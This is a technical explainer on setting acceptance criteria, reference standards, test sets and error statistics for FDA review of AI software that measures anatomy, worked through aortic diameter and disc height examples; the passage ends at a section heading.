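Segmentation errors don't follow a bell curve closely. Most are small and a few are very large, so a limit on the average error needs a second limit on large errors, such as "no more than 1% of patients off by over 5 mm". The Tokyo radiologists met their 1.5 mm limit on average error despite a 14 mm error, because one error of that size adds less than 0.2 mm to an average over 79 patients. Even without outliers, 1.5 mm is fairly loose for this decision. If errors followed a bell curve, it would correspond to a standard deviation of about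 1.9 mm, and the software would measure 14% of 53 mm aortas as 55 mm or more.

Acceptable error has to be calculated separately for decisions about growth. A constant bias cancels out when a clinician subtracts one year's reading from the next, but random errors do not. If the errors on the two scans are independent, the difference has 1.4 times the standard deviation of a single reading, so a tool with a standard deviation of 2 mm shows growth of 3 mm or more in 14% of aortas that have not changed. At 1.2 mm, it does so in 4%. Beckman acknowledges that measurement error makes growth of 1 to 2 mm a year hard to document. For patients without a heritable disease or a two-leaflet aortic valve, the guideline requires 3 mm of growth in each of two consecutive years. That removes most false alarms, because a reading that is too high this year makes next year's growth look smaller.

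All of this depends on the threshold being right, and the evidence for 55 mm is weaker than its inclusion in three guidelines suggests. Oweini and colleagues trace it to a 1997 study of 230 patients, which found that risk rose sharply at 60 mm and proposed operating at 55 mm to leave a margin. According to Beckman, the early studies measured the aorta at the time of the complication and without a centreline. Even a perfect modern tool would therefore not reproduce the measurements behind the threshold.

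Grewal, Bacour and colleagues (2026), in *Dissection dimensions differ*, measured the aortas of 1,388 patients after a dissection had begun, and only 19.5% were 55 mm or wider. The share was probably lower before the dissection, because a dissection can widen the aorta.

Researchers also don't know how much harm it does to operate on a 53 mm aorta. Mayo Clinic's *Treatment In Thoracic Aortic Aneurysm* describes a trial that randomly assigns patients with aortas of 50 to 55 mm to early surgery or monitoring. Tundra Space's *Treatment in Thoracic Aortic Aneurysm*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a target of 610 patients and a completion date of May 2035. Until then, the 5% in the example is a judgement about how often the software may move a patient across a surgical threshold that surgeons dispute.

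### Starting from expert disagreement

Clinicians already act on radiologists' measurements, so a tool that agrees with a radiologist as closely as a second radiologist does should do no extra harm. This argument is sensible where no treatment threshold exists, as with disc height, but it depends on the experts measuring the same thing by the same rule, and measuring it well enough for the clinical decision.

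If two readers make independent errors with the same standard deviation, the differences between their measurements have a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large. Requiring a tool to agree with one reader as closely as the other reader does therefore means that its errors can vary no more than a single reader's. The effect of this requirement depends on who the readers are and what they measure.

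Four studies report the spread between two readers' measurements of the thoracic aorta. *Assessment of the thoracic aorta after aortic root replacement* covers patients who had already had surgery, and *Critical appraisal of multidimensional CT measurements following acute open repair* includes scans taken before a dissection was repaired. The readers in *Feasibility and Validity of a Standardized Protocol for Measuring Thoracic Aortic Aneurysm* followed a fixed protocol. *Reliability of non-contrast magnetic resonance angiography-derived aortic diameters in Marfan patients* compares measurements from the inner and outer edges of the vessel. The table converts each spread into the error of a single reader, and then into the share of 53 mm aortas that such a reader would measure as 55 mm or more.

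| What the readers measured | Limits of agreement | Error of one reader (standard deviation) | 53 mm aortas read as 55 mm or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending aorta after surgery, MRI with contrast | −2.7 to 3.1 mm | 1.0 mm | 3% |
| Mid-ascending aorta before dissection repair, CT | −2.5 to 5.5 mm | 1.4 mm | 8% |
| Ascending aorta in Marfan patients, MRI, inner edges | −4.7 to 4.4 mm | 1.6 mm | 11% |
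| Maximum diameter of thoracic aneurysms, fixed protocol | −5.4 to 4.7 mm | 1.8 mm | 14% |
| Ascending aorta in Marfan patients, MRI, outer edges | −11.4 to 10.2 mm | 3.9 mm | 30% |

In the Marfan study, the choice of edge alone moves the figure from 11% to 30%. A manufacturer that gives its readers no protocol therefore gets a looser limit, and a weak tool can pass if it is no more erratic than they are. The limit can also be stricter than necessary, because readers agree closely on clear images and a tool for finding grossly enlarged aortas doesn't need to be that precise.

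The calculation leaves out errors that both readers share, such as those from a blurred scan. It also leaves out systematic disagreement. One reader of the dissection scans measured 1.5 mm wider than the other on average, and those figures alone do not show which reader was right.

### Starting from the predicate

A 510(k) compares a new device with a predicate, so the predicate's error is an obvious source for the limit on acceptable error. The FDA recommends objective reference values where they exist, such as the known lesion sizes in a widely accepted phantom, because the manufacturer can then check both devices against the same true values.

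The method assumes that the predicate's error was acceptable originally and is acceptable for the new use. If the predicate passed on a loose limit, its successor can too. Suppose a predicate's error has a standard deviation of 1.5 mm, and reviewers accept a new tool that is 0.5 mm worse because the difference looks trivial. If two later products each add another 0.5 mm, with the previous product as predicate, the standard deviation reaches 3 mm. The share of 53 mm aortas measured as 55 mm or more then rises from 9% to 25%.

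The predicate's figures may also come from a different task. If radiologists corrected its output during testing and the new tool runs without correction, equal error rates don't show that the two tools measure equally well. Clinical use can change too. In 2022 the guideline that Beckman led lowered the surgical threshold from 55 to 50 mm for selected patients, and the makers of an older product may have had little reason to test it closely around 50 mm. Published figures from two different sets of patients are a poor basis for comparison anyway, so the manufacturer should run both tools on the same scans if it can obtain the predicate.

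### When the methods disagree

When a measurement is used to make a known clinical decision, the error limit should be based on that decision, because only that starting point connects the error to what happens to a patient. Expert disagreement then helps show whether the limit is achievable, and the predicate device shows how much error the market already accepts.

In the 55 mm example, the decision requires a standard deviation of 1.2 mm, and only the readers of the post-surgical scans did better than that. A manufacturer that compares its tool with a single reader whose own error is 1.4 mm will struggle to demonstrate 1.2 mm, however good the tool is. The manufacturer can average several readers' measurements to get a more reliable reference. It can also narrow the intended use to finding enlarged aortas, and have a radiologist remeasure every patient whose reading is above, say, 45 mm.

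## Building the reference standard and the test set

If the reference value is wrong, a test can fail good software or pass bad software. The manufacturer has to decide where the correct values will come from, and whose scans to use, before it can calculate any error.

### Where the correct value comes from

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes a reference standard as the best available representative truth for each case. The agency asks manufacturers to explain how they established that truth and how uncertain it is. For a measurement, the reference standard usually comes from a phantom, a better method of measuring the same patient, or a panel of experts.

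A phantom has known dimensions, so a manufacturer can use a tube machined to 40 mm to measure how slice thickness, X-ray dose or scanner model affects the reading. But the tube doesn't beat, has no calcium in its wall and has no neighbouring vein for the outline to leak into. Some software can't measure it at all. For example, the aortic program that Katakol and colleagues built looks for landmarks such as the centre of the aortic valve, which a plastic tube lacks. Developers can instead use a phantom shaped like a chest, or insert a synthetic aorta of known width into a real scan. The FDA says a manufacturer that inserts a synthetic aorta should explain how it generated the data and why they suit the purpose. If a manufacturer has tested a semi-automated tool only on phantoms, the FDA also wants it to explain why the tool can be expected to match a manual one on patients' scans.

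A better scan of the same patient can serve as the reference while keeping the real anatomy. Suzuki and colleagues used contrast CT as the reference for software that read scans without contrast. Someone still had to measure the contrast scans, so this reduces the readers' error but does not remove it. The two scans also have to be taken close together in time, because an aneurysm may grow between them.

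A surgical specimen is a much less convincing reference standard for a size than for a diagnosis. Shrestha, a physician at the consultancy Innolitics who has surveyed how makers of FDA-cleared products set their reference standards, ranks tissue and surgical findings highest, quantitative imaging next and experts' reading of images lowest. That ranking makes sense for a diagnosis, since a pathologist can usually settle whether a lung nodule is cancer. But an aorta under blood pressure is wider than the same aorta lying empty on a table, and tissue shrinks in fixative. Specimens also come only from patients who had surgery, so a test set that depends on them will contain few small aortas.

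That leaves expert readers for most measurement tools, and Shrestha reports that using several of them is the norm.

### Combining the readers

One bad reading can shift the mean of the readers' measurements. If five readers measure an aorta at 41, 42, 42, 43 and 52 mm, the mean is 44 mm, about 2 mm higher than it would be without the last reader's mistake. The median is 42 mm. But when nobody makes such a mistake and the errors follow a bell curve, the median of five readings varies about 20% more than the mean.

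Some manufacturers use three readers and average the two readings that agree best, in order to discard outliers. However, two readings out of three often lie close together by chance. If the readers' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the average of the closest two readings has a standard deviation of about 1.6 mm, compared with 1.2 mm for the mean of all three and 1.4 mm for the mean of two readers picked at random. In that case, using only two readers would give a better reference. The rule makes sense only if large mistakes are common.

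A cheaper arrangement has two readers measure every scan and brings in a third only when they disagree by more than a set amount. Shrestha mentions 5 mm or 10% as possible triggers, but admits that precedents are few and any figure is hard to justify. The two usual surgical thresholds for the aorta are 5 mm apart, so with a 5 mm trigger, two readers could disagree about whether a patient qualifies for surgery and the third would never see the scan.

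Outlines need a different rule, because an outline is not a single number. The simplest is a majority vote on each pixel. With three readers, a pixel belongs to the aorta if at least two of them included it. STAPLE, a widely used algorithm, estimates each reader's reliability from all the outlines and gives the more reliable readers more weight. STAPLE has no independent reference to compare the outlines with, so it estimates reliability from agreement, and a careful reader among sloppy ones can get too little weight.

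The manufacturer could also take the union (every pixel that any reader included) or the intersection (only the pixels that all of them included). Suppose three readers draw circles 39, 40 and 42 mm wide around the same centre. A majority vote gives 40 mm, the union 42 mm and the intersection 39 mm. Adding readers tends to make the union larger, because a single generous outline extends it.

*Whole anterior visual pathway segmentation from high-resolution MRI using artificial intelligence*, a study of the nerve pathway from the eyes into the brain, used the union of the readers' outlines as its reference. The researchers acknowledge that the union may slightly overstate volume, but argue that it makes their Dice scores conservative, since the software scores lower when it leaves out tissue that only one reader included. That is reasonable for a Dice score, but for a volume measurement the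 same reference would make software that includes too much tissue look accurate.

The manufacturer can calculate the reference diameter from the agreed outline. Shrestha recommends this, using geometric steps simple enough to test on their own. Testing them separately is important because if the same code converts both the software's outline and the reference outline into diameters, its errors cancel. For example, code that measured a curved aorta on a horizontal slice would overstate both diameters by several millimetres, and the comparison would show no error. Having the readers measure the diameter directly in at least some patients would expose the problem.

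### How the readers' error changes the result

Suppose again that each reader's errors have a standard deviation of 2 mm and are independent of the other readers' errors. The standard deviation of the mean of *n* readings is 2 mm divided by the square root of *n*, so the mean of five readers still varies by about 0.9 mm. The test measures the difference between the software and this imperfect reference. If the software's own errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 mm, and are independent of the readers' errors, the variances add:

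√(1.5² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.75 mm

The software therefore looks about 17% worse than it is. The table shows the same software against panels of different sizes.

| Readers averaged | Standard deviation of the reference | Apparent error of software whose true error is 1.5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 3 | 1.2 mm | 1.9 mm |
| 5 | 0.9 mm | 1.75 mm |
| 10 | 0.6 mm | 1.6 mm |

With an acceptance criterion of 1.7 mm, the same software would fail against a panel of five readers and pass against a panel of ten. The manufacturer should choose the panel size before setting the criterion, or at least at the same time.

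The manufacturer can correct the apparent error by estimating the panel's variance from the spread of its readings and subtracting it, which in this example brings 1.75 mm back to 1.5 mm. The correction is valid only if the software and the readers err independently. On a blurred scan they may all put the edge in the same wrong place, which makes the apparent error too small, and the subtraction then reduces it further. A reviewer would also want to see the uncorrected figure.

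### Errors that more readers cannot remove

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between readers. If all five learned at the same hospital to include the vessel wall, and the software's measurand excludes it, their mean is too wide by twice the thickness of the wall. The mean of 500 such readers would have the same error. Compared with that mean, software that measured correctly would appear to read low. Software trained on those readers' outlines would reproduce their error and appear unbiased, which is worse because the results would give no sign of a problem. A written measuring protocol and readers from different hospitals both help. A phantom can reveal the shared error because its true width doesn't depend on how the readers were trained.

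Readers also stop being independent if they see the software's output first. Suppose the true diameter is 53 mm and the software reports 57 mm. A reader who starts from the software's line and corrects half of the error will record 55 mm, so the test will show an error of 2 mm instead of 4 mm. The Tokyo researchers could see the 14 mm miss only because their reference came from separate manual measurements. If their two radiologists had created the reference by correcting the software's output, the miss would have looked like a near-perfect result.

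Shrestha prefers that experts label cases separately and advises against having them label every case together in a live meeting, where one strong personality can sway the rest. The FDA recommends that each annotator work without knowing the others' decisions. It also asks manufacturers to describe how they hid the device's output from the people who set the reference, and the reference from the people who used the device.

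The FDA asks how many readers there were, what qualifications they had, what protocol they followed, what data they saw, how they settled disagreements and how much their readings varied. It also asks how cases with a missing or doubtful reference were handled. Dropping the scans on which experts disagreed makes the test easier, because many of those scans will also be difficult for the software.

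### Keeping the test data separate

Neural networks can memorise features of their training scans that have nothing to do with anatomy, so testing on those scans, or on closely related ones, overstates performance. Engineers call this overlap between training and test data *data leakage*. A chest CT has hundreds of slices, and neighbouring slices are nearly identical. If a developer shuffles all the slices and sets aside a fifth for testing, almost every test slice will have a near-copy in the training set. Testing on a later scan of a training patient is also leakage, so developers have to split the data by patient and keep all of a patient's scans in the same set.

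Leakage can also happen through the developers. A team that tests its software, adjusts it and tests it again on the same scans gradually fits the software to those scans, even if the network never trains on them. The FDA therefore asks for controls that keep the test data away from the developers, and for an account of any difference between the version tested and the version released.

At a minimum, the development and test sets should contain different patients. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, a 2026 review, explains what each kind of split can show. A random split of patients tests performance only within the same mixture of hospitals and scanners. Holding out a whole site tests the effect of different equipment and patients, and holding out a later period tests the effect of changes in clinical practice. The FDA says test data should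 generally come from sites that took no part in development.

Even then, an "external" hospital may share scanning protocols, regional habits and a similar mix of patients with the hospitals that supplied the training data, as *Non-Invasive Assessment of Tertiary Lymphoid Structure in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a review of liver cancer imaging, notes. A reviewer can learn more from a list of scanner models, slice thicknesses and diagnoses than from the hospital's name.

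The overlap can also hide a shortcut. One of the FDA's examples is a set of skin photographs in which the melanomas have a ruler beside them, so a network can learn to recognise the ruler. If the test photographs have rulers too, the test won't reveal the problem. The equivalent for aortic software would be a data set in which every large aneurysm came from one referral centre with one scanner. The software might learn to report bigger diameters for that scanner's images, and doing so would improve its score on a test that used more of the same data.

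### Choosing the cases

The test set needs enough patients at every size in the intended use. A routine sample won't include enough large aortas, so the manufacturer has to seek out patients with aortas near 50 and 55 mm. Enriching the test set this way changes the average error. Suppose the average error is 0.8 mm in aortas under 45 mm and 2 mm in larger ones. In a clinic where 5% of patients have large aortas, the overall average is 0.86 mm. In a test set with equal numbers of each, it is 1.4 mm. Both figures are correct, but a surgeon can't use either to judge the likely error at 55 mm, so the manufacturer should report the two groups separately.

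The test set for a fully automated tool also needs cases where the tool is likely to fail. For an aorta, these include clot along the wall, heavy calcification, a previous graft and motion blur. For the disc tool, they include collapsed discs, a curved spine and an extra lumbar vertebra. In people with an extra vertebra, the software may measure a disc correctly but assign it to the wrong level.

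Cleaning the data can also remove difficult cases. The FDA accepts removing bad scans from training data, but says test data should be processed only as scans will be in real use. Software that rejects poor images needs particular care. The FDA compares two hypothetical skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model. The app that rejects more photographs scores better, perhaps only because it has excluded the difficult patients.

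The FDA's remedy is to report the share of rejected cases and recalculate the result as if the software had failed on all of them. If a tool rejects 20 of 200 scans and makes no gross error on the other 180, its worst-case failure rate is 10%. This is harsh on a measuring tool, because a radiologist who gets no number knows to measure by hand. But it stops a manufacturer from making its software look more accurate by leaving rejected scans out of the results.

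The FDA generally expects separate results for subgroups defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity, disease, site and scanner, and by the user's skill where that matters. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and it may want a higher proportion of US data for AI than for other devices, because a model can be sensitive to local patterns. A subgroup needs enough patients for a formal statistical test only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers", which is open to wide interpretation.

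Software with high overall sensitivity can still perform poorly in a small subgroup. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case. If *S* is the overall sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that the software detects) and *x* is the subgroup's share of the test set, the subgroup's sensitivity could be as low as 1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*. For a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% in studies where 47% of patients were women, the sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it could be zero.

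These are limits, not estimates, because they assume that all the software's mistakes fall in one group. An average error in millimetres can hide the same problem even when the errors are less concentrated. If the average error is 1 mm in 90% of patients and 3 mm in the other 10%, the overall average is 1.2 mm, which looks fine.

Few published studies report enough for a reader to check how the software performs in different patient groups. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of commercial radiology AI, and only 77 gave both the number of patients and the results for any subgroup by sex, age or ethnicity. Newer studies did not report these more often than older ones, and company sponsorship made no clear difference.

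The FDA's public records also give little detail about testing. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for about half. Fewer than a third of the clinical evaluations gave results by sex, and a quarter addressed age. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, most of them for radiology, and reports that only 18.4% of the records named the test sites. Manufacturers may have given the agency more than it published, so these figures are better evidence of what a hospital can find out than of what the companies tested.

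### What happens at new sites

The largest recent test of segmentation software at unfamiliar hospitals is a competition on brain tumours. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, evaluated 41 models on MRI scans from 32 institutions, 24 of which had supplied no training data. They sent the models to the hospitals instead of collecting the scans. This design is useful for manufacturers too, because it avoids most of the privacy obstacles to sharing scans and keeps the test data from the developers.

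The models did well on average, but performance fell at some institutions. The top-ranked model had a good average Dice score but failed badly on individual patients. Zenk and colleagues suggest that current algorithms may not be robust enough for wide use without adaptation to each hospital. The models were competition entries from 2021 and 2022, not certified products, and a ragged tumour is harder to outline than an aorta. For measurement software, the most important finding is that the weaker sites and individual failures were visible only because the test covered so many institutions.

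Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, all six models tested on both internal and external data did somewhat worse on the external data. One was a fracture classifier trained on younger patients, and its false-positive rate rose sharply in older ones. Six models is a small sample, and the drops were in classification performance, which doesn't convert directly into measurement error in millimetres.

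By contrast, *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification* (2026), a study of lung lesions in pneumonia, reports broadly similar performance at an outside hospital. Median Dice scores there were 0.829 on GE scanners, 0.832 on Siemens and 0.850 on Philips, with no statistically significant difference. The researchers call this preliminary because the groups were small, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

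Many published studies tested their algorithms too narrowly to show how well they generalise. *Deep learning for MRI-based acute and subacute ischaemic stroke lesion segmentation* scored algorithms on criteria such as sample size, number of sites and scanners, and external testing, and rated two as highly generalisable and 19 as low. Surprisingly, the studies with better ratings also reported higher Dice scores, so a narrow test doesn't always inflate results. A manufacturer with a good tool may lose little by testing it broadly.

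### How many patients

The more patients a test includes, the more precisely it can estimate the error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 mm, the 95% confidence interval for the average error is about ±0.8 mm with 25 patients, ±0.4 mm with 100 and ±0.2 mm with 400. The FDA generally wants manufacturers to compare the end of the interval, not just the estimate, with the acceptance criterion. Suppose the limit on bias is 1 mm and the software reads 0.7 mm high on average. The interval reaches 1.5 mm with 25 patients, so the software fails, but only 0.9 mm with 400, so it passes.

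These figures assume one measurement per patient. The disc tool produces five, and their errors are correlated because a blurred scan or an unusual spine affects all of them. A common approximation is to divide the total number of measurements by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of measurements per patient and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same patient. With five discs per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 200 discs from 40 patients provide about as much information as 67 independent discs.

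Treating them as 200 would make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. The FDA asks manufacturers to allow for this and names the bootstrap as one method. The analyst draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, keeping each patient's discs together, and recalculates the error. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the error varies.

Detecting rare gross errors takes far more patients than estimating averages. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with seeing none, roughly 3/*n*. For 200 patients without a gross failure, the limit is about 1.5%, so a hospital that runs 2,000 scans a year through the software could still get 30 gross errors. With one failure in 79 patients, the sample size of the Tokyo study,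 the limit is about 6%.

| Patients tested, no gross failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, fewer than half of the records gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300. A test of 300 patients is just large enough to support a claim of "no more than 1% gross errors", and only if there are none. Software that makes gross errors in 0.5% of patients, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of making none in 300 patients. A manufacturer that wants to make the claim needs a larger test that allows a few gross errors.

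The limit also applies only to the mix of patients in the test. If four of the 200 patients had thick clot along the wall of the aorta and the software measured all four correctly, the failure rate in such patients could still be as high as 53%. To bring that limit down to 5%, the manufacturer would need to test about 60 such patients with no failures.

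## Computing the error

After running its software on the test set, a manufacturer has the software's reading and a reference value for every patient. Most of the statistics that reviewers look for summarise the differences between them. The table shows an invented test of an aortic tool on ten patients, which is far too few for a submission but means readers can check every sum by hand. The last column gives the tool's reading on a second scan a few minutes later. It shows how much readings vary between scans, which matters when judging whether an aorta has grown.

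| Patient | Reference (mm) | Tool, first scan (mm) | Difference (mm) | Tool, second scan (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 33 | +1 | 34 |
| 2 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 34 |
| 3 | 38 | 40 | +2 | 40 |
| 4 | 41 | 40 | −1 | 41 |
| 5 | 44 | 45 | +1 | 45 |
| 6 | 47 | 50 | +3 | 48 |
| 7 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 51 |
| 8 | 53 | 54 | +1 | 54 |
| 9 | 56 | 55 | −1 | 54 |
| 10 | 59 | 63 | +4 | 64 |

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), an RSNA project to standardise measurements from scans. According to RSNA (2023), a broader committee was due to take over QIBA's governance that December, but the FDA's guidance still uses QIBA's terms.

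### Bias and mean absolute error

Bias is the sum of the differences divided by the number of patients, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Here the differences add up to 10 mm across 10 patients, so the bias is 10/10 = 1.0 mm, and the tool reads high on average.

The mean absolute error ignores the signs, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. The sizes of the ten errors add up to 14 mm, so the mean is 1.4 mm. If the manufacturer had set a limit of 2 mm on this statistic, the tool would pass. Yet patient 10's reading is 4 mm too high, and the tool measures patient 6's 47 mm aorta as 50 mm, the surgical threshold for selected patients.

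A manufacturer can remove a consistent bias by subtracting it from every reading. In this example, the correction would only reduce the mean absolute error from 1.4 to 1.2 mm, because most of the error is scatter. The manufacturer would also have to test the correction on new patients, since it estimated the 1.0 mm bias from these ones.

### The spread of the errors

The standard deviation of the differences, *s*, describes the scatter around the bias. The squared distances of the ten differences from 1.0 add up to 24, and dividing by *n* − 1 gives the variance:

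s = √(24/9) ≈ 1.63 mm

The limits of agreement are the bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations:

1.0 ± 1.96 × 1.63, or −2.2 to +4.2 mm

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall in this range. The range is easier for a surgeon to use than the mean absolute error because it shows that a single reading may plausibly be up to about 4 mm above the reference or 2 mm below it.

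Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, introduced limits of agreement to medical readers. They recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two methods before calculating the limits, to see whether errors grow with size. If they do, a single pair of limits is too wide for small structures and too narrow for large ones. Where the error is proportional to size, as it often is for volumes, they suggest taking logarithms, which turns the limits into ratios. Their example compares two ultrasound measurements of how fast the heart muscle shortens, and one method gave between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other's value in about 95% of cases.

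The total deviation index, the error that a stated share of readings stay within, combines bias and scatter in one number. Escaramís, Ascaso and Carrasco (2010), in *The Total Deviation Index estimated by Tolerance Intervals*, describe a common approximation. It multiplies the square root of the average squared difference by a constant from the normal distribution, which is 1.645 for a 90% share. The ten squared differences average 3.4, so:

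1.645 × √3.4 ≈ 3.0 mm

Nine of the ten differences are within 3 mm. The manufacturer can also do the calculation in reverse, choosing a boundary and computing the share of differences that falls inside it. This share is the coverage probability, which is about 88% here for a 3 mm boundary.

The tutorial *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data* recommends the index when nobody can specify an acceptable difference in advance. The user calculates the boundary and then decides whether it is narrow enough. That is reasonable for research, but the protocol of a regulatory test should state both the boundary and the share of readings that must fall within it, such as "90% of readings within 3 mm".

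### What ten patients allow

The bias and limits of agreement would differ in another sample of ten patients. The standard error of the bias is s/√n, or 0.52 mm. For the limits of agreement, Bland and Altman give a standard error of about √(3s²/n), or 0.89 mm. The 95% confidence interval for each extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the estimate, where 2.26 is the *t* value for nine degrees of freedom.

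| Statistic | Estimate (mm) | 95% confidence interval (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.0 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.4 | 0.5 to 2.3 |
| Lower limit of agreement | −2.2 | −4.2 to −0.2 |
| Upper limit of agreement | 4.2 | 2.2 to 6.2 |

The estimated mean absolute error is within the tool's 2 mm limit, but the upper end of its interval is above the limit, so the true value could be as high as 2.3 mm. The data do not establish that the tool is biased, because the interval for the bias includes zero.

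The interval for each limit of agreement is always about 1.7 times as wide as the interval for the bias. A study large enough to estimate the average error precisely may therefore still give only a rough estimate of the large errors. With 100 patients and the same scatter, the upper limit would be 4.2 mm, give or take 0.6 mm.

Those approximate intervals are too optimistic when the sample is small. They extend equally far on both sides of the estimate, and *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman’s approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement* (Shieh, 2018) shows that this is undesirable. The exact interval for the upper limit in this example is about 2.9 to 7.2 mm, so the approximation understates the worst case by a millimetre. *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis* also covers exact intervals and methods for studies with several measurements per patient, such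 as the lumbar tool's five discs.

*To tolerate or to agree* presents the tolerance interval as an alternative to the limits of agreement. This interval is wide enough to contain 95% of all differences with a stated confidence, so it accounts for sampling uncertainty. For the ten patients, the interval with 95% confidence runs from −4.5 to +6.5 mm. Escaramís and colleagues apply the same idea to the total deviation index. The estimated index is 3.0 mm, but its upper bound is about 4.9 mm, so a manufacturer claiming "90% of readings within 4 mm" would need more patients.

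*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large comparison of methods for calculating confidence intervals, found that reliable and precise intervals could need from tens to thousands of patients, depending on the task, the metric and how the researchers averaged the results. Classification needed far more patients than segmentation, because in classification each patient contributes only a right or wrong answer. Counting gross errors also gives only a yes or no for each patient, so it is likely to need more patients too.

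### Why correlation does not show agreement

Many papers report the correlation coefficient *r* between software and reference, and it is usually high. For the ten patients it is 0.99. It measures how closely the points fall along a straight line, which can have any upward slope. If a fault made the tool multiply every reading by 1.1, the correlation would still be 0.99, but the bias would rise from 1.0 to 5.65 mm.

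Correlation also depends on which patients are tested. The ten reference values range from 32 to 59 mm, and an error of a few millimetres is small compared with that range. If the same ten errors occurred on aortas between 50 and 54.5 mm, spaced half a millimetre apart, *r* would fall to 0.76, even though the tool would be just as accurate. A manufacturer can therefore raise its correlation by adding very small and very large aortas to the test, and a hospital that compares the *r* of two products is partly comparing the patient groups they were tested on.

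Bland and Altman's example compares two devices that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people, the readings had a correlation (*r*) of 0.94. The limits of agreement ran from one device reading about 80 litres a minute lower than the other to 76 higher, on readings mostly between 400 and 650. Bland and Altman judged this unacceptable for clinical use. They also call a significance test on *r* irrelevant, since it would be amazing if two methods of measuring the same thing were unrelated.

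The intraclass correlation coefficient and the concordance correlation coefficient are better because they penalise a constant bias, but, as Escaramís and colleagues note, they still depend on the range of values in the sample. The total deviation index avoids this dependence and is in millimetres.

### Linearity

Linearity, meaning that readings rise in proportion to the true value, matters most when measuring growth. A tool whose readings rise only 0.9 mm for each true millimetre would report 4.5 mm of growth when the aorta grew by 5 mm.

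The usual check fits a straight line to the readings. For the ten patients the line is:

tool = 1.04 × reference − 0.8 mm

A perfect tool would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The 95% confidence interval for this slope is about 0.90 to 1.18, so data from ten patients aren't enough to distinguish a good tool from one that understates growth by 10%. The manufacturer should also look for a curve in the plot, because a line fits a gentle curve well overall but misses at both ends.

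Phantoms of several known widths suit this test better than patients do. The fit assumes that the reference values are exact, and errors in them flatten the slope. The flattening is negligible when the reference values span 27 mm but can be substantial when they span only 5 mm.

### Why overlap does not show size

The Dice coefficient is twice the volume that two segmentations share, divided by the sum of their volumes. Developers of segmentation software usually report it first, but it is a poor guide to measurement error, as examples with simple shapes show.

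| True shape | Software's outline | Dice | Error in diameter | Error in volume or area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm sphere | 9 mm sphere, same centre | 0.84 | −1 mm | −27% of volume |
| 50 mm sphere | 49 mm sphere, same centre | 0.97 | −1 mm | −6% of volume |
| 10 mm sphere | 10 mm sphere, 2 mm to one side | 0.70 | None | None |
| 55 mm circle | 52 mm circle, same centre | 0.94 | −3 mm | −11% of area |

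The two spheres with the same 1 mm error get very different scores. The shifted copy gets the worst score in the table, although its diameter and volume are exactly right. The circle, which could be a cross-section of an aorta, scores 0.94 even though its error is large enough to make an aorta at the surgical threshold measure 3 mm below it.

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) shows that Dice can mislead, for example when structures are small or have complicated shapes, when boundaries are important, or when the reference standard is imperfect. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) recommends separate averages for small and large structures. A single average over a mixed set depends on how many small structures the set contains.

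Because Dice depends on organ size, it can make fair software look biased, or hide real bias. *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient* (2025) tested this without a model, by altering the reference outlines of many organs by a uniform 1 mm and comparing the resulting scores by sex. For small structures, the average Dice differed between men and women by 0.03 purely because of organ size, and a 3 mm alteration produced gaps of up to 0.06. A manufacturer that finds a gap of that size between the sexes can't tell from Dice alone whether its software works worse for one of them, but it could tell from the error in millimetres.

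Measuring the distance between outlines avoids part of the problem. In both concentric spheres, the software's surface lies half a millimetre inside the true one, so the distance is the same whatever the sphere's size. But the shifted copy still has an error by this measure, because its surface is up to 2 mm out of place.

Developers need to compute the error in the quantity the tool reports. *Need for Objective Task-Based Evaluation of Image Segmentation Algorithms for Quantitative PET* did this for software that outlines lung tumours. It scored each algorithm by overlap and by the bias in the tumour measurement, averaged over the range of true values. Dice and surface distances are still useful for finding out why a measurement failed, for instance when the segmentation has leaked into a vein.

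### Telling growth from measurement error

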